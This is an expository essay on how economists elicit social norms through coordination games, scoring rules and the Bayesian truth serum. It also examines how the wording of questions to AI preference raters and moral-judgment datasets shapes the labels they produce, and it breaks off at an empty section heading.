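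Beliefs about what a manager should do cannot be checked against actual conduct. Opinion matching creates a benchmark by collecting opinions first, but nobody can verify that people meant what they said. In the coordination game, the benchmark is the participants' own ratings. A bonus for a "usually" question can therefore reward knowledge of conduct, while a bonus for a "should" question rewards knowledge of other people's answers. Even a bonus for a "usually" question does not give people information they lack, so managers who have seen only their own office's letters may guess badly however much they could earn.

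The same people can answer the two kinds of question very differently. In the basic version of the experiment by Plaß, 95% of 111 participants personally rated giving a fair share as somewhat or very appropriate, and 96% expected most others to agree, but only 63% expected others to give one. The researcher could compare this expectation with what participants actually gave, and 74% had given a fair share.

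### Paying for a whole distribution

A single guess shows little about how sure someone is, or how divided they think the group is. Charness and colleagues describe an approach by the economist Eugen Dimant that asks participants to spread ten points over the possible answers, giving more points to the answers they think more likely. In the example, players in a group game contribute between zero and four tokens to a common pot. Participants can distribute their points according to what they think players contributed, or what they think players said one should contribute.

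A quadratic scoring rule turns these points into money. If p_i is the share of points on answer i, and answer j turns out to be the true one, the payment is

Q_j(p) = α + 2βp_j − β(p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²)

Here α and β set the size of the payment. With both at 0.5, participants earn between $0 and $1. Suppose someone puts six points on a contribution of two tokens, three points on three tokens and one point on four tokens. The squares add up to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the player whose choice determines the payment contributed two tokens, the participant earns

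0.5 + (2 × 0.5 × 0.6) − (0.5 × 0.46) = $0.87

The payment would be $0.57 for a contribution of three tokens, $0.37 for four, and $0.27 for zero or one.

The squared terms make honesty pay on average. If q_i is the probability that the participant really assigns to answer i, the expected payment is

α + β(q_1² + … + q_n²) − β[(p_1 − q_1)² + … + (p_n − q_n)²]

The part in square brackets is zero when the reported shares equal the real beliefs, and any other report makes it larger and reduces the payment. The participant in the example expects to earn $0.73 by reporting honestly. Putting all ten points on two tokens would earn $1 with 60% probability and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.60.

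But some people prefer a safe payment to a higher average. Placing two points on each of the five answers guarantees $0.60, so a cautious participant may report more doubt than they feel. Charness and colleagues note that the rule rewards honesty only among people who are indifferent to risk. The rule also needs a true answer to score reports against. For a question about conduct, that can be what another player did, but for a "should" question it can only be what another person said, so the rule measures beliefs about an injunctive norm instead of the norm itself.

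In another approach, participants distribute 100 tokens to predict how a group's answers are spread. The more their prediction overlaps with the actual spread, the higher their chance of winning a fixed prize. If someone predicts 60, 30 and 10 for three options and the group's figures are 40, 40 and 20, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80, which gives an 80% chance of winning. Since the reward depends on matching the full spread, participants have a reason to include minority views in their predictions.

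A full distribution, like the coordination game, can't always distinguish two rival norms from a single permissive one, because it doesn't show whether the people who approve of one action disapprove of another. Panizza and colleagues therefore asked participants to draw a separate profile for each norm they thought existed, rating every action, and then to estimate how common each profile was. Participants reported four to five normative views on average, even for the dictator game, which is usually assumed to have one clear norm. This casts some doubt on that assumption, although the task itself may also encourage people to draw more profiles.

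Schmidt (2025) adapted the coordination game to capture uncertainty. As Charness and colleagues explain, participants distribute 100 tokens over the four appropriateness ratings for an action instead of choosing a single rating. Everyone earns €0.20 for each token they placed on the rating that received the most tokens on average. A participant who puts 70 tokens on "somewhat inappropriate" and 30 on "very inappropriate" earns €14 if the first rating receives the most, €6 if the second does, and nothing otherwise.

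The spread of tokens is harder to interpret under this payment rule than under the quadratic rule. Someone who thinks the first rating has a 70% chance of winning and the second a 30% chance would earn €11.60 on average from a 70/30 split, but €14 by placing every token on the first. Splitting the tokens protects against earning nothing, so the spread reflects caution as well as uncertainty about the norm. Someone unworried by risk would place every token on one rating and look certain, even with considerable doubt. Schmidt still found that people were less likely to comply with a norm when they were more uncertain about it, which suggests the spread contains useful information.

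### Paying for a person's own view

None of these bonuses rewards people for revealing what they personally think. Drazen Prelec, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), proposed a scheme that does. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If a respondent gives answer k, the score is

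ln(x_k / g_k) + w[x_1 ln(y_1 / x_1) + … + x_n ln(y_n / x_n)]

In this formula, x_i is the share of respondents who gave answer i, g_i is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_i is this respondent's prediction. The first term is positive if the chosen answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted. The second term, with a positive weight w, penalizes inaccurate predictions.

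Suppose that 60% of managers say one should send the accurate letter and 40% favor the glowing one. Those who favor the accurate letter predict an even split, and the others predict that 30% will favor it. The geometric mean of the predictions is then about 41% for the accurate letter and 57% for the glowing one. Choosing the accurate letter scores ln(0.60 / 0.408), or about 0.39, and choosing the glowing one scores about −0.36. With w equal to 1, the prediction term is about −0.02 for managers who chose the accurate letter and −0.19 for the others, so their total scores are 0.37 and −0.55. The researcher then converts the scores into money.

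The scheme depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others, as the managers in the example do. Someone who favors accuracy will then expect it to be more common than people predict on average, which is what the first term rewards. The scheme works even for unpopular opinions. A manager who believes that only 20% of colleagues favor accuracy can still expect the average prediction to be below 20%, and so has a reason to report a view that the coordination game would penalize.

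Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from the same prior beliefs and interpret their own opinions in the same way. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, however. Most respondents also could not work out from the formula why they should be truthful, so they would have to take the researcher's word for it.

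### What a bonus changes

The theoretical case for payment is stronger than its usual effect on answers. In the largest set of experiments, Fallucchi and colleagues asked 5,114 people in the United Kingdom to match the most common rating, and offered only some of them a bonus for doing so. The first study offered £1 for each match on three vignettes, which was generous for a task of about five minutes.

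Paid participants spent 320 seconds on the study, compared with 305 for unpaid participants. Afterward, 50% of paid participants and 46% of unpaid participants remembered what a clock in one of the vignettes had shown. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also reversed the answer scale without warning for a vignette about a stolen wallet, to see whether unpaid participants would carelessly tick the wrong end. Again, they found no significant difference.

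In Fallucchi and colleagues' study, the bonus made people less tolerant of a company that raises the price of a drug after demand increases. The mean rating was −0.79 without payment and −0.87 with it. The researchers had included this vignette because they suspected that thinking about money would make people more tolerant of profit-seeking. They planned to test only for greater tolerance, so they reported no effect, but a two-sided test would have found a clear difference. The ratings also varied less with payment. One possible reason is that people who might have given a milder rating switched to "very inappropriate" because they expected it to be the most common answer.

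Payment mattered more when participants had something to gain from their answer. In the second study, 2,512 people transcribed strings of characters, some deliberately hard to tell apart. The researchers truthfully told them whether they had done better or worse than another participant, then asked how socially appropriate it would be to give a £0.50 bonus to the better performer. Without payment for matching, those who had done worse gave this rule a mean rating of 0.63, compared with 0.71 among those who had done better. The difference was small, with a pooled effect size of d = −0.165, where d is the gap in standard deviations. When participants could earn £1 for matching, both groups had a mean of 0.67 and d was 0.015.

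The result supports paying people whose interests are at stake, but the evidence is weaker than the pooled figure suggests. The first unpaid sample, of 484 people, showed almost no bias (d = −0.019), while the second, of 1,020, showed more (d = −0.228). The researchers collected the paid sample later instead of randomly assigning people to be paid or unpaid. The bias was significantly smaller with payment only at the 5% level in a one-sided test. In an experiment, Amasino and coauthors (2023) similarly found self-serving answers when they asked for unpaid personal opinions about redistributing money, but not when they used the coordination game. The two tasks also asked for different beliefs, so payment may not explain the whole difference.

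Other direct comparisons mostly found that payment did not matter. Huffman and colleagues randomly assigned 751 people in the United States to five methods, including paid and unpaid versions of the coordination game and of the guessing step in a two-stage method. Payment had no significant effect on ratings in the standard or bully version of the dictator game. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, recruited 1,228 people online and found that paid ratings did not differ significantly from unpaid answers about either personal views or the views of most people.

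These comparisons used the dictator game, where personal opinions and the shared standard are similar. If nearly everyone approves of an equal split and knows that others do, a person can report their own opinion instead of the shared standard and still give the right rating. König-Kersting makes this point and warns that the methods could give different results where the two differ. The mean ratings in that study also covered an unusually narrow range, from −0.10 to 0.56, which left less room for the methods to differ.

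Plaß's experiment provides some evidence that payment matters. Participants who could earn 25p for identifying the most common opinion did so 40.5% of the time, compared with 28.2% for those offered nothing. Each group had only about 110 people, and the test was one-sided, though here Plaß had predicted the direction. Unlike the comparisons of average ratings, this experiment checked individual guesses against an answer the researcher knew. A bonus could improve such guesses without changing the average much, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

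### Whose view people think they are reporting

Payment can reward the right answer only if people know which question to answer. In the first study by Fallucchi and colleagues, about two in five participants did not know this, with or without a bonus. The article's main text does not break down their errors, so this is only an upper limit on how many people confused appropriateness with frequency, reading "should" as "usually". In their conclusion, the researchers describe the main confusion as one between personal opinion and the views of others.

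The second study asked a similar question with three options instead of four, and 61% of unpaid and 72% of paid participants answered correctly, a statistically significant improvement. In the experiment by Huffman and colleagues, almost half of those assigned to the coordination game failed a comprehension question at the first attempt, compared with fewer than 10% of the evaluators who gave their own ratings. The evaluators had an easier test because they chose between the correct answer and an obviously wrong one, while the coordination group also saw the tempting option of reporting their own beliefs.

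Some of the confusion comes from the ambiguous wording of the original instructions. König-Kersting tested a version that asked directly how most people would rate the action. Afterward, 63% of participants who read this version correctly recalled whose views they were supposed to report, compared with 47% of those who read the original. When all participants first had to pass a comprehension check, the figures were 79% and 62%. The clearer wording raised correct recall by about 16 percentage points each time, a larger improvement than the bonus produced in either study by Fallucchi and colleagues. The two projects used different tests and groups of people, but the comparison suggests trying clearer instructions before larger bonuses.

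In these experiments, König-Kersting found similar rating patterns among people who understood the task and people who did not, but cautions that this may again reflect the overlap between personal opinions and norms in the dictator game. A task about disputed behavior would be a more demanding test. For AI training, the main warning from these figures is that respondents can produce plausible, stable averages while interpreting the question differently.

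The methods may also differ in how sensitive they are to context. Huffman and colleagues report that participants in the paid coordination game rated taking money 0.22 lower on average than withholding it, for divisions that left the dictator with more than the stranger. The gap was 0.43 among evaluators, who gave their own unpaid ratings. One explanation is that participants who were unsure how others would answer focused less on the difference between giving and taking.

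The evaluators' ratings also fitted the choices of Krupka and Weber's original dictators slightly better than the other ratings. But their advantage over the paid coordination game was less than two points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of model fit, which is weak evidence. A separate comparison by Aycinena and coauthors, summarized by Charness and colleagues, used other variations of the dictator game and favored the coordination game over opinion matching and a method based on token distributions. The two studies do not identify a method that reliably predicts behavior best.

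### Answers that look good

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is a particular concern for opinion matching because nobody pays for honesty in the first step. Suppose managers privately approve of glowing letters but tell a researcher they favor accuracy. If they expect their colleagues to do the same, their best guess in the second step is that most people will say "accuracy". The bonus then rewards them for predicting insincere answers accurately, and the researcher may mistake those answers for a norm.

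In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) tried to produce this bias in the laboratory by varying the threat that third-party monitors would punish participants. In one treatment, people might therefore want to misreport their beliefs about a version of the dictator game. The effect was relatively small and not statistically significant. Exploratory results suggested that awareness of a reason to misreport matters. According to Charness and colleagues, Aycinena and colleagues also concluded that the bias threatens the method only if participants realize, in the second step, that others had the same reason to lie. The experiment is therefore somewhat reassuring about everyday topics, but less so about sensitive ones where everyone knows which answer is safe.

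Fallucchi and colleagues looked for a related bias in an unpaid version of the coordination game. They showed 1,497 men a photograph of a male or female researcher and asked them to match other men's ratings of behavior such as career-related sexism. A separate check had confirmed that men expected women to disapprove more. Which photograph they saw made almost no difference to the ratings (d = −0.033). But a photograph on a screen is a weak form of social pressure, and the instructions clearly told participants to report what other men thought, so the result is weaker evidence about how people would answer if someone asked for their own opinion in person.

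### The methods compared

| Method | What people report | What earns a bonus | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid belief survey | Their own view, or what they think others do or approve of | Nothing | Whichever belief the question names | No reward for care or honesty |
| Coordination game | How appropriate each action is | Giving the most common rating | The perceived shared standard, as a proxy for an injunctive norm | Many people misunderstand the task, and private dissent stays hidden |
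| Opinion matching | Their own view, then a guess about others' views | A correct guess | Personal normative beliefs and normative expectations | The first step depends on unpaid honesty |
| Guesses about behavior | How many people did something | A guess that matches the count | Empirical expectations, which together indicate a descriptive norm | Researchers need a record of behavior |
| Quadratic scoring rule | How likely each answer is | Points on the answer that proves true | Beliefs about a whole distribution | Cautious people overstate their doubt |
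| Token coordination game | Tokens spread over the ratings of an action | Tokens on the rating that wins overall | The perceived shared standard and uncertainty about it | The spread mixes uncertainty with caution |
| Bayesian truth serum | Their own view and a prediction of others' answers | A surprisingly common answer and an accurate prediction | Personal views, including unpopular ones | It needs strong assumptions and is hard to explain |

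## What AI raters and norm datasets are asked now

In the economists' experiments, many participants misread whose view they were supposed to report, even though the task depended on that distinction. Instructions for AI raters are usually less specific. Most published examples ask for the rater's own view but do not make clear whether that means the rater's taste or their judgment of what the assistant should do. Few ask what other people would approve of, and none of the examples below ask what people usually do.

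### Instructions for preference training

OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022, was an early language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Its raters had to consider whether outputs were helpful, honest and harmless, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that training combined their feedback into a single reward. For borderline cases, OpenAI's published instructions told raters to choose the output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task.

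Raters make different kinds of judgments under these criteria. Whether the intern's letter contains a false statement is a factual label. Whether it could harm the next employer is partly a prediction, and whether that harm should rule it out is a personal normative belief. In borderline cases, raters give a preference. A rater who couldn't decide how to weigh honesty against kindness would ask themselves which letter they would like to receive, and a manager who wants to help the intern might like the glowing one.

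OpenAI also selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, which was one of four selection criteria according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). People who understood "harmless" differently from the researchers were less likely to get the job, which could make the wording look clearer than it was. Applicants who knew about this criterion also had a reason to predict the researchers' answers, much as players in the coordination game predict one another's.

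Less is public about how companies train their current models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. The two more recent examples below come from research datasets, and raters of commercial models may follow quite different instructions.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters were instructed to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to rank responses by how well they fit their preferences, values and interests. These instructions exclude guesses about what others approve of, but they combine liking with approving, so a rater who enjoys the glowing letter and also values honesty has to decide which matters more.

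*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user. Participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions avoided suggesting that a more personalized answer was better. The question measures preference, which none of the five terms in the first table covers. Someone can prefer to receive a flattering answer and still think that an assistant should not give it.

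People can change their answers even when a question clearly asks for their preference. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favored the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some answers change for reasons other than confusion between "should" and "usually".

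Comparisons also leave out the reason for a choice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons don't let raters separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. They therefore analyzed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, a survey of people in 75 countries. The survey asked participants to imagine instructing an AI and to describe the traits they believed it should consistently show. This question elicits personal normative beliefs about the AI's behavior.

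Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and every other value appeared in fewer than a quarter. Some people took truthfulness to mean giving claims with sources, others giving expert opinion, and others giving unpopular views. Many distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which raters cannot express by choosing between two responses. The percentages depend on how the researchers coded the answers, and two human coders agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Still, the answers show that people can understand a "should" question in the same way and apply different standards to it.

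### Datasets of moral and social judgment

Some researchers collect moral judgments directly, to study them or to train systems that predict them. The dataset Social Chemistry 101 (2020) contains about 292,000 short "rules of thumb" about everyday behavior. A rule for the intern's case might be that one should be honest in a reference. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's raters were asked, among other things, what share of people would probably agree with a rule. The options were under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over 90%.

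This question asks for a normative expectation, because the rater estimates what others think one should do. A rater who finds inflated references harmless could still answer "over 90%" for the rule about honesty. The bands have gaps, so someone who expects 60% agreement has to choose between 50% and 75–90%. A larger problem is that most rules had only one rater, and there are no recorded opinions to check that rater's estimate against, as there are in opinion matching.

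For 400 of the rules, the dataset has answers from 50 raters each. Galarnyk and colleagues measured agreement among these raters using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and found −0.032. The raters did not necessarily answer at random, because alpha measures whether people distinguish the rules in the same way and can also be near zero when they give similar answers to every rule. Still, an alpha this low gives little reason to trust one person's estimate of how much more support one rule has than another. All the raters lived in the United States, so many of them may have taken "people" to mean Americans.

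*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) takes its judgments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. In one case, the poster shut the door on a salesperson before they could speak, and a friend called this rude. All seven commenters with recorded votes blamed the salesperson. The dataset contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes, with a median of eight votes per story.

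Lourie and colleagues place this work in "descriptive ethics", the study of what moral judgments people make rather than which judgments are correct. Each vote still expresses a commenter's personal normative belief about right and wrong, and the tally shows how common that belief is among those who commented. It does not show how often people shut doors on salespeople, so it does not measure a descriptive norm. It also does not establish an injunctive norm, which requires people to recognize the standard jointly. Forum members can read one another's verdicts, which makes some joint recognition possible but also means that earlier votes may influence later ones. To limit this influence, the researchers counted only direct replies to the original post.

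They kept the full spread of votes because many stories divided the forum. An ordinary model that predicts a 50% share for "the author is wrong" could mean that opinion is evenly split, or that the model has no idea what people think. To tell these apart, Lourie and colleagues had their model produce a positive weight α for each verdict. The predicted share of verdict j is then

α_j / (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_n)

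With two verdicts, weights of 1 and 1 and weights of 50 and 50 both predict an even split. Weights of 1 and 1 make every possible share equally likely, while weights of 50 and 50 give a probability of about two-thirds that the true share is between 45% and 55%. The size of the weights therefore distinguishes a divided community from an uncertain model, but it doesn't show whether the voters had the same question in mind.

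Scruples also includes 10,000 pairs of actions, and paid workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one example, all five workers judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The workers gave their personal normative beliefs by comparing two options, the same format that preference training uses. Like other preference comparisons, their choices cannot show whether they thought either action was wrong. The researchers vetted workers by estimating their reliability from their agreement with others, which may also have excluded some careful people with unusual views.

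In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on both datasets, among others. The system answers descriptions of everyday acts with short verdicts such as "it's rude". Philosophers have criticized the project, and its mix of sources also makes the verdicts hard to interpret. Users cannot tell from a verdict whether it derives from a rule that a worker wrote, a view that members of a forum shared, or a comparison between two acts. If they read it as what most people approve of, they are assuming that these sources measure the same thing.

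### Two questions for the same rater

Asking each rater two questions lets researchers compare the answers. Galarnyk and colleagues describe an approach called vicarious offense, introduced by Weerasooriya and coauthors (2023), in which raters say whether they find a text offensive and also consider whether others would. It builds on Prelec's Bayesian truth serum and, like opinion matching, separates raters' own views from their beliefs about other people's. But offense is not the same as disapproval, since someone can find a joke offensive and still think people should be free to tell it.

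The largest published example from an AI company is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants reviewed requests on contested subjects, each with four possible responses, and ranked the responses by their own preference. The dataset OpenAI released with the study also contains a later ranking of the same responses by what participants thought would be best for the world, along with their written explanations of both rankings.

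A manager might personally prefer the glowing letter but think the world would be better off if references were accurate. The "world" ranking is closer to a personal normative belief than the first ranking because raters are asked to judge impartially, but it is still the rater's own judgment. Raters are not asked in either case what other people approve of or usually do.

OpenAI has not reported how often the two rankings differed. Its 2025 account discusses the personal ranking, and a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the criteria raters gave for their choices. The data are public, though, and one request, which asks whether people should stop eating beef, gives an idea of the pattern. Of the 14 raters who assessed it, eight gave identical rankings both times, and five changed only ties or the order of the lower places. One switched their first choice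 from a response that defended beef as part of cultural heritage to a neutral summary, explaining that the summary took no side.

A single request out of about 1,000 is not enough to estimate the rate for the whole dataset. The raters also gave the two rankings one after the other, always in the same order, so some may have repeated the first to save effort. One pasted the same explanation under both. Computing the rate over the full dataset would give a better measure of how much the wording mattered, and a new study that varied the order would be better still.

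Before ranking, the raters could also mark responses as unacceptable. On the beef question, one rater marked all four responses as unacceptable but still ranked them, while another accepted and ranked all four. Their rankings alone would not have revealed this difference. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of such differences, in which each person assigns every option a value and approves of those that reach a personal threshold. Two people can then rank the options identically but approve of different ones. These approvals recover part of what the coordination game measures by having people rate every action, although they reflect each person's own standard and not a shared one.

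Raters in OpenAI's study also scored criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, with positive scores for things the model should do and negative scores for things it should avoid. They could add their own criteria, and after data cleaning there were about 15,000 across 986 requests. Examples include presenting both sides of a policy and not implying that poor people are lazy. The scored criteria express raters' personal normative beliefs about what the assistant should do much more explicitly than a ranking does.

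Hitzig and colleagues then had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the requests, to test whether the criteria predicted the rankings. When two responses had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. The lower figure for individuals partly reflects disagreement among them, since the scores average many people's views. It could also reflect a difference between what people say a model should do and what they choose, but the test was not designed to separate the two explanations.

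The table classifies the questions from these projects, with preference as a separate category.

| Source of the question | What raters report | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Whether outputs are helpful, honest and harmless, and which they would rather receive in borderline cases | Factual label, personal normative belief and preference, combined |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Which response best fits their preferences, values and interests | Preference and personal normative belief, combined |
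| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer they would prefer to receive | Preference |
| PRISM's written question | What traits an AI should show | Personal normative belief |
| Social Chemistry 101 | What share of people would agree with a rule | Normative expectation |
| Scruples, forum votes | Who was in the wrong | Personal normative belief |
| Scruples, paired actions | Which act is less ethical | Personal normative belief |
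| Vicarious offense | Whether a text offends them, and whether it would offend others | Own reaction, and a belief about others' reactions |
| OpenAI, personal ranking | Which response they prefer | Preference |
| OpenAI, world ranking | Which response is best for the world | Personal normative belief |

No row contains an empirical expectation. Raters may still take common practice into account, but their answers would not record that belief separately.

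### Whether raters may use their own judgment

Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation and advise researchers to choose between them deliberately. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and their disagreement is part of what researchers want to learn. In prescriptive annotation, all raters apply the same guideline, so disagreement suggests that someone made a mistake or that the guideline is unclear. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between descriptive and injunctive norms.

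Their distinction is about how much freedom raters have, while the distinction between norms is about the subject of the question, so either approach can be used for either kind of norm. On what is acceptable, a developer could ask raters whether they think the manager should send the accurate letter, or whether the letter complies with a written honesty policy. On what is usual, the developer could ask how common raters believe glowing letters are, or give them 100 real letters and a definition of "glowing" and have them count. In each pair, only the first option leaves the answer to the rater's own view.

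Raters' free answers can show how opinion is distributed, but not which opinion the model should follow. A guideline can produce consistent labels, but the standard then comes from whoever wrote it. High agreement among raters shows only that they applied the guideline in the same way, not that they or anyone else approves of it.

### Standards written by the developer

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a standard of this kind. In the 2025 study, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' personal ones about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because OpenAI had previously trained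 the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec, turning answers about what people preferred into proposals about what models should do. Moving from preferences to proposals requires its own argument. OpenAI acknowledged that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences, which might not account for wider social effects such as large-scale political manipulation. Its staff weighed the proposals against safety policy and practical constraints, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. The staff did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

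OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec groups its guidance under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

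Under this arrangement, raters have less say over the standard. A developer with a written standard can collect rule-violation labels by asking them whether a response complies with it, instead of asking which response they think is right. Raters would still have to interpret broad terms such as "care", and the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance that might have settled smaller questions. The public also keeps an advisory role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

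OpenAI was already comparing public opinion with its own standard in 2025, so this arrangement predates the October version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to show what a model should do in difficult cases. Such examples also give raters little help with the responses they are most likely to disagree about.

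According to Newsroom America, one addition to the new Spec is a default on following relevant social norms, and the Spec's account of care also mentions professional norms. For the intern's letter, the relevant norm could be descriptive (the glowing reference that managers usually send) or injunctive (the accurate one they agree they should send). A rater checking whether a draft follows professional norms would need to know which of the two to apply.

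## How the wording of the question changes the labels

A rater who has to choose between two professional norms will give a clearer answer if the instructions name one of them. Survey researchers have studied for decades how much difference a few words can make. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite a classic example in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to changes in wording than questions about facts.

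The most direct test for AI training would show two groups of raters the same outputs, then ask one group what the assistant should write and the other what people would usually write. None of the studies described here does this. Most keep the items the same but change a related part of the task, such as whether raters report facts or judge a rule, or what raters believe their answers are for.

### Is the feature present, or does it break the rule?

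The largest of these experiments is by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four simple rules, modeled on real ones, and chose 2,000 photographs or online comments for each. An item breaks a rule if it has any of three features.

| Rule | Features that break it | Drop in reported violations when people judged the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | A lot of bare skin; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
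| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

One group of participants gave factual labels. They never saw the rule and said whether each of three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. Another group gave rule-violation labels. They read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged each item, and 3,373 people in the United States and Canada took part.

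Because each rule depends entirely on its three features, the two methods should give the same result, but people reported fewer violations in all four settings when they judged the rule directly. With 20 raters per item, a gap of 15 to 20 points means that three or four fewer raters report a violation, which is enough to turn an 11 to 9 majority for a violation into a majority against it.

The share of items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% is no evidence that any particular comment got different labels. The evidence of a difference for comments comes from the average over all 2,000. In most settings, the difference was larger for items on which raters disagreed. Of the meals where at least 20% of the factual labels conflicted with the rest, 63% had significantly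 different labels.

How the researchers combined the factual labels might explain part of the gap, because one mistaken "yes" was enough to make an item count as a violation. If participants wrongly reported each of three features 5% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of items with none of the features would count as violations. But people who judged the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. They could have left features out to fit a verdict they had already given. In a smaller check, however, asking about the features before the verdict did not significantly change the verdicts. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either.

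Another possible explanation is that people who read the rule knew more about the situation. A skirt may look short for an office but not for a party. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third group about the features and told them the purpose, for example to evaluate whether the clothes were suitable for an office or school. This group's labels still differed significantly from the rule-violation labels on average. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the factual labels (p = 0.22 and 0.08). For comments, it increased the share of items whose factual labels differed significantly from the rule-violation labels from about 4% to 10%. The third group knew the purpose but did not have to decide whether the rule was broken, so making that decision seems to be part of what makes people more lenient.

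Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong factual label only misdescribes a picture. They did not vary the consequences of a verdict, so this remains a hypothesis. It also fits the pattern across settings imperfectly, since the gap was smaller for clothes and comments, where the verdict most obviously applies to a person, than for meals and dogs. But the settings are hard to compare because the features also differ in vagueness.

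The result suggests that fewer raters would say the intern's letter "breaks the honesty policy" than would say it "contains a false statement", even if the policy forbids every false statement. It applies to injunctive and descriptive norms only by analogy, because raters in the experiment did not estimate how common fried school meals are or say whether the rule against them was a good one. But if raters answer two questions differently when logic requires the same answer, a developer has little reason to assume that "should" and "usually" are interchangeable, since those questions can have different answers.

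### What the difference does to trained models

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on either the factual labels or the rule-violation labels and tested them on new items, using people's rule-violation labels as the correct answers. In every setting, classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where there were none. For comments, accuracy varied so much between training runs that the difference was not significant in some statistical tests.

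On average, the loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40% noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from factual to rule-violation labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.54%. Keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.12%, although which model did better depended partly on the random starting point of training. Developers often put great effort into choosing a model, and the choice of question deserves similar attention.

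These comparisons treat the human verdict as correct, which favors the classifier trained on verdicts. That makes sense for a system meant to reproduce human judgment. But Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people judge better when they start from the facts or from the verdict. A school that wanted to apply its meal rule strictly might prefer the factual labels.

Someone who buys a dataset needs to know which question its raters were asked, so Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to publish their labeling prompts. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF for language models is partly survey research and falls short of that field's standards, including those for checking that a question measures what it is supposed to. After reading OpenAI's public reports from 2017 onward, they conclude that current disclosure is too limited to meaningfully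 evaluate how well these systems reflect a range of views.

### When people know that an AI is learning from them

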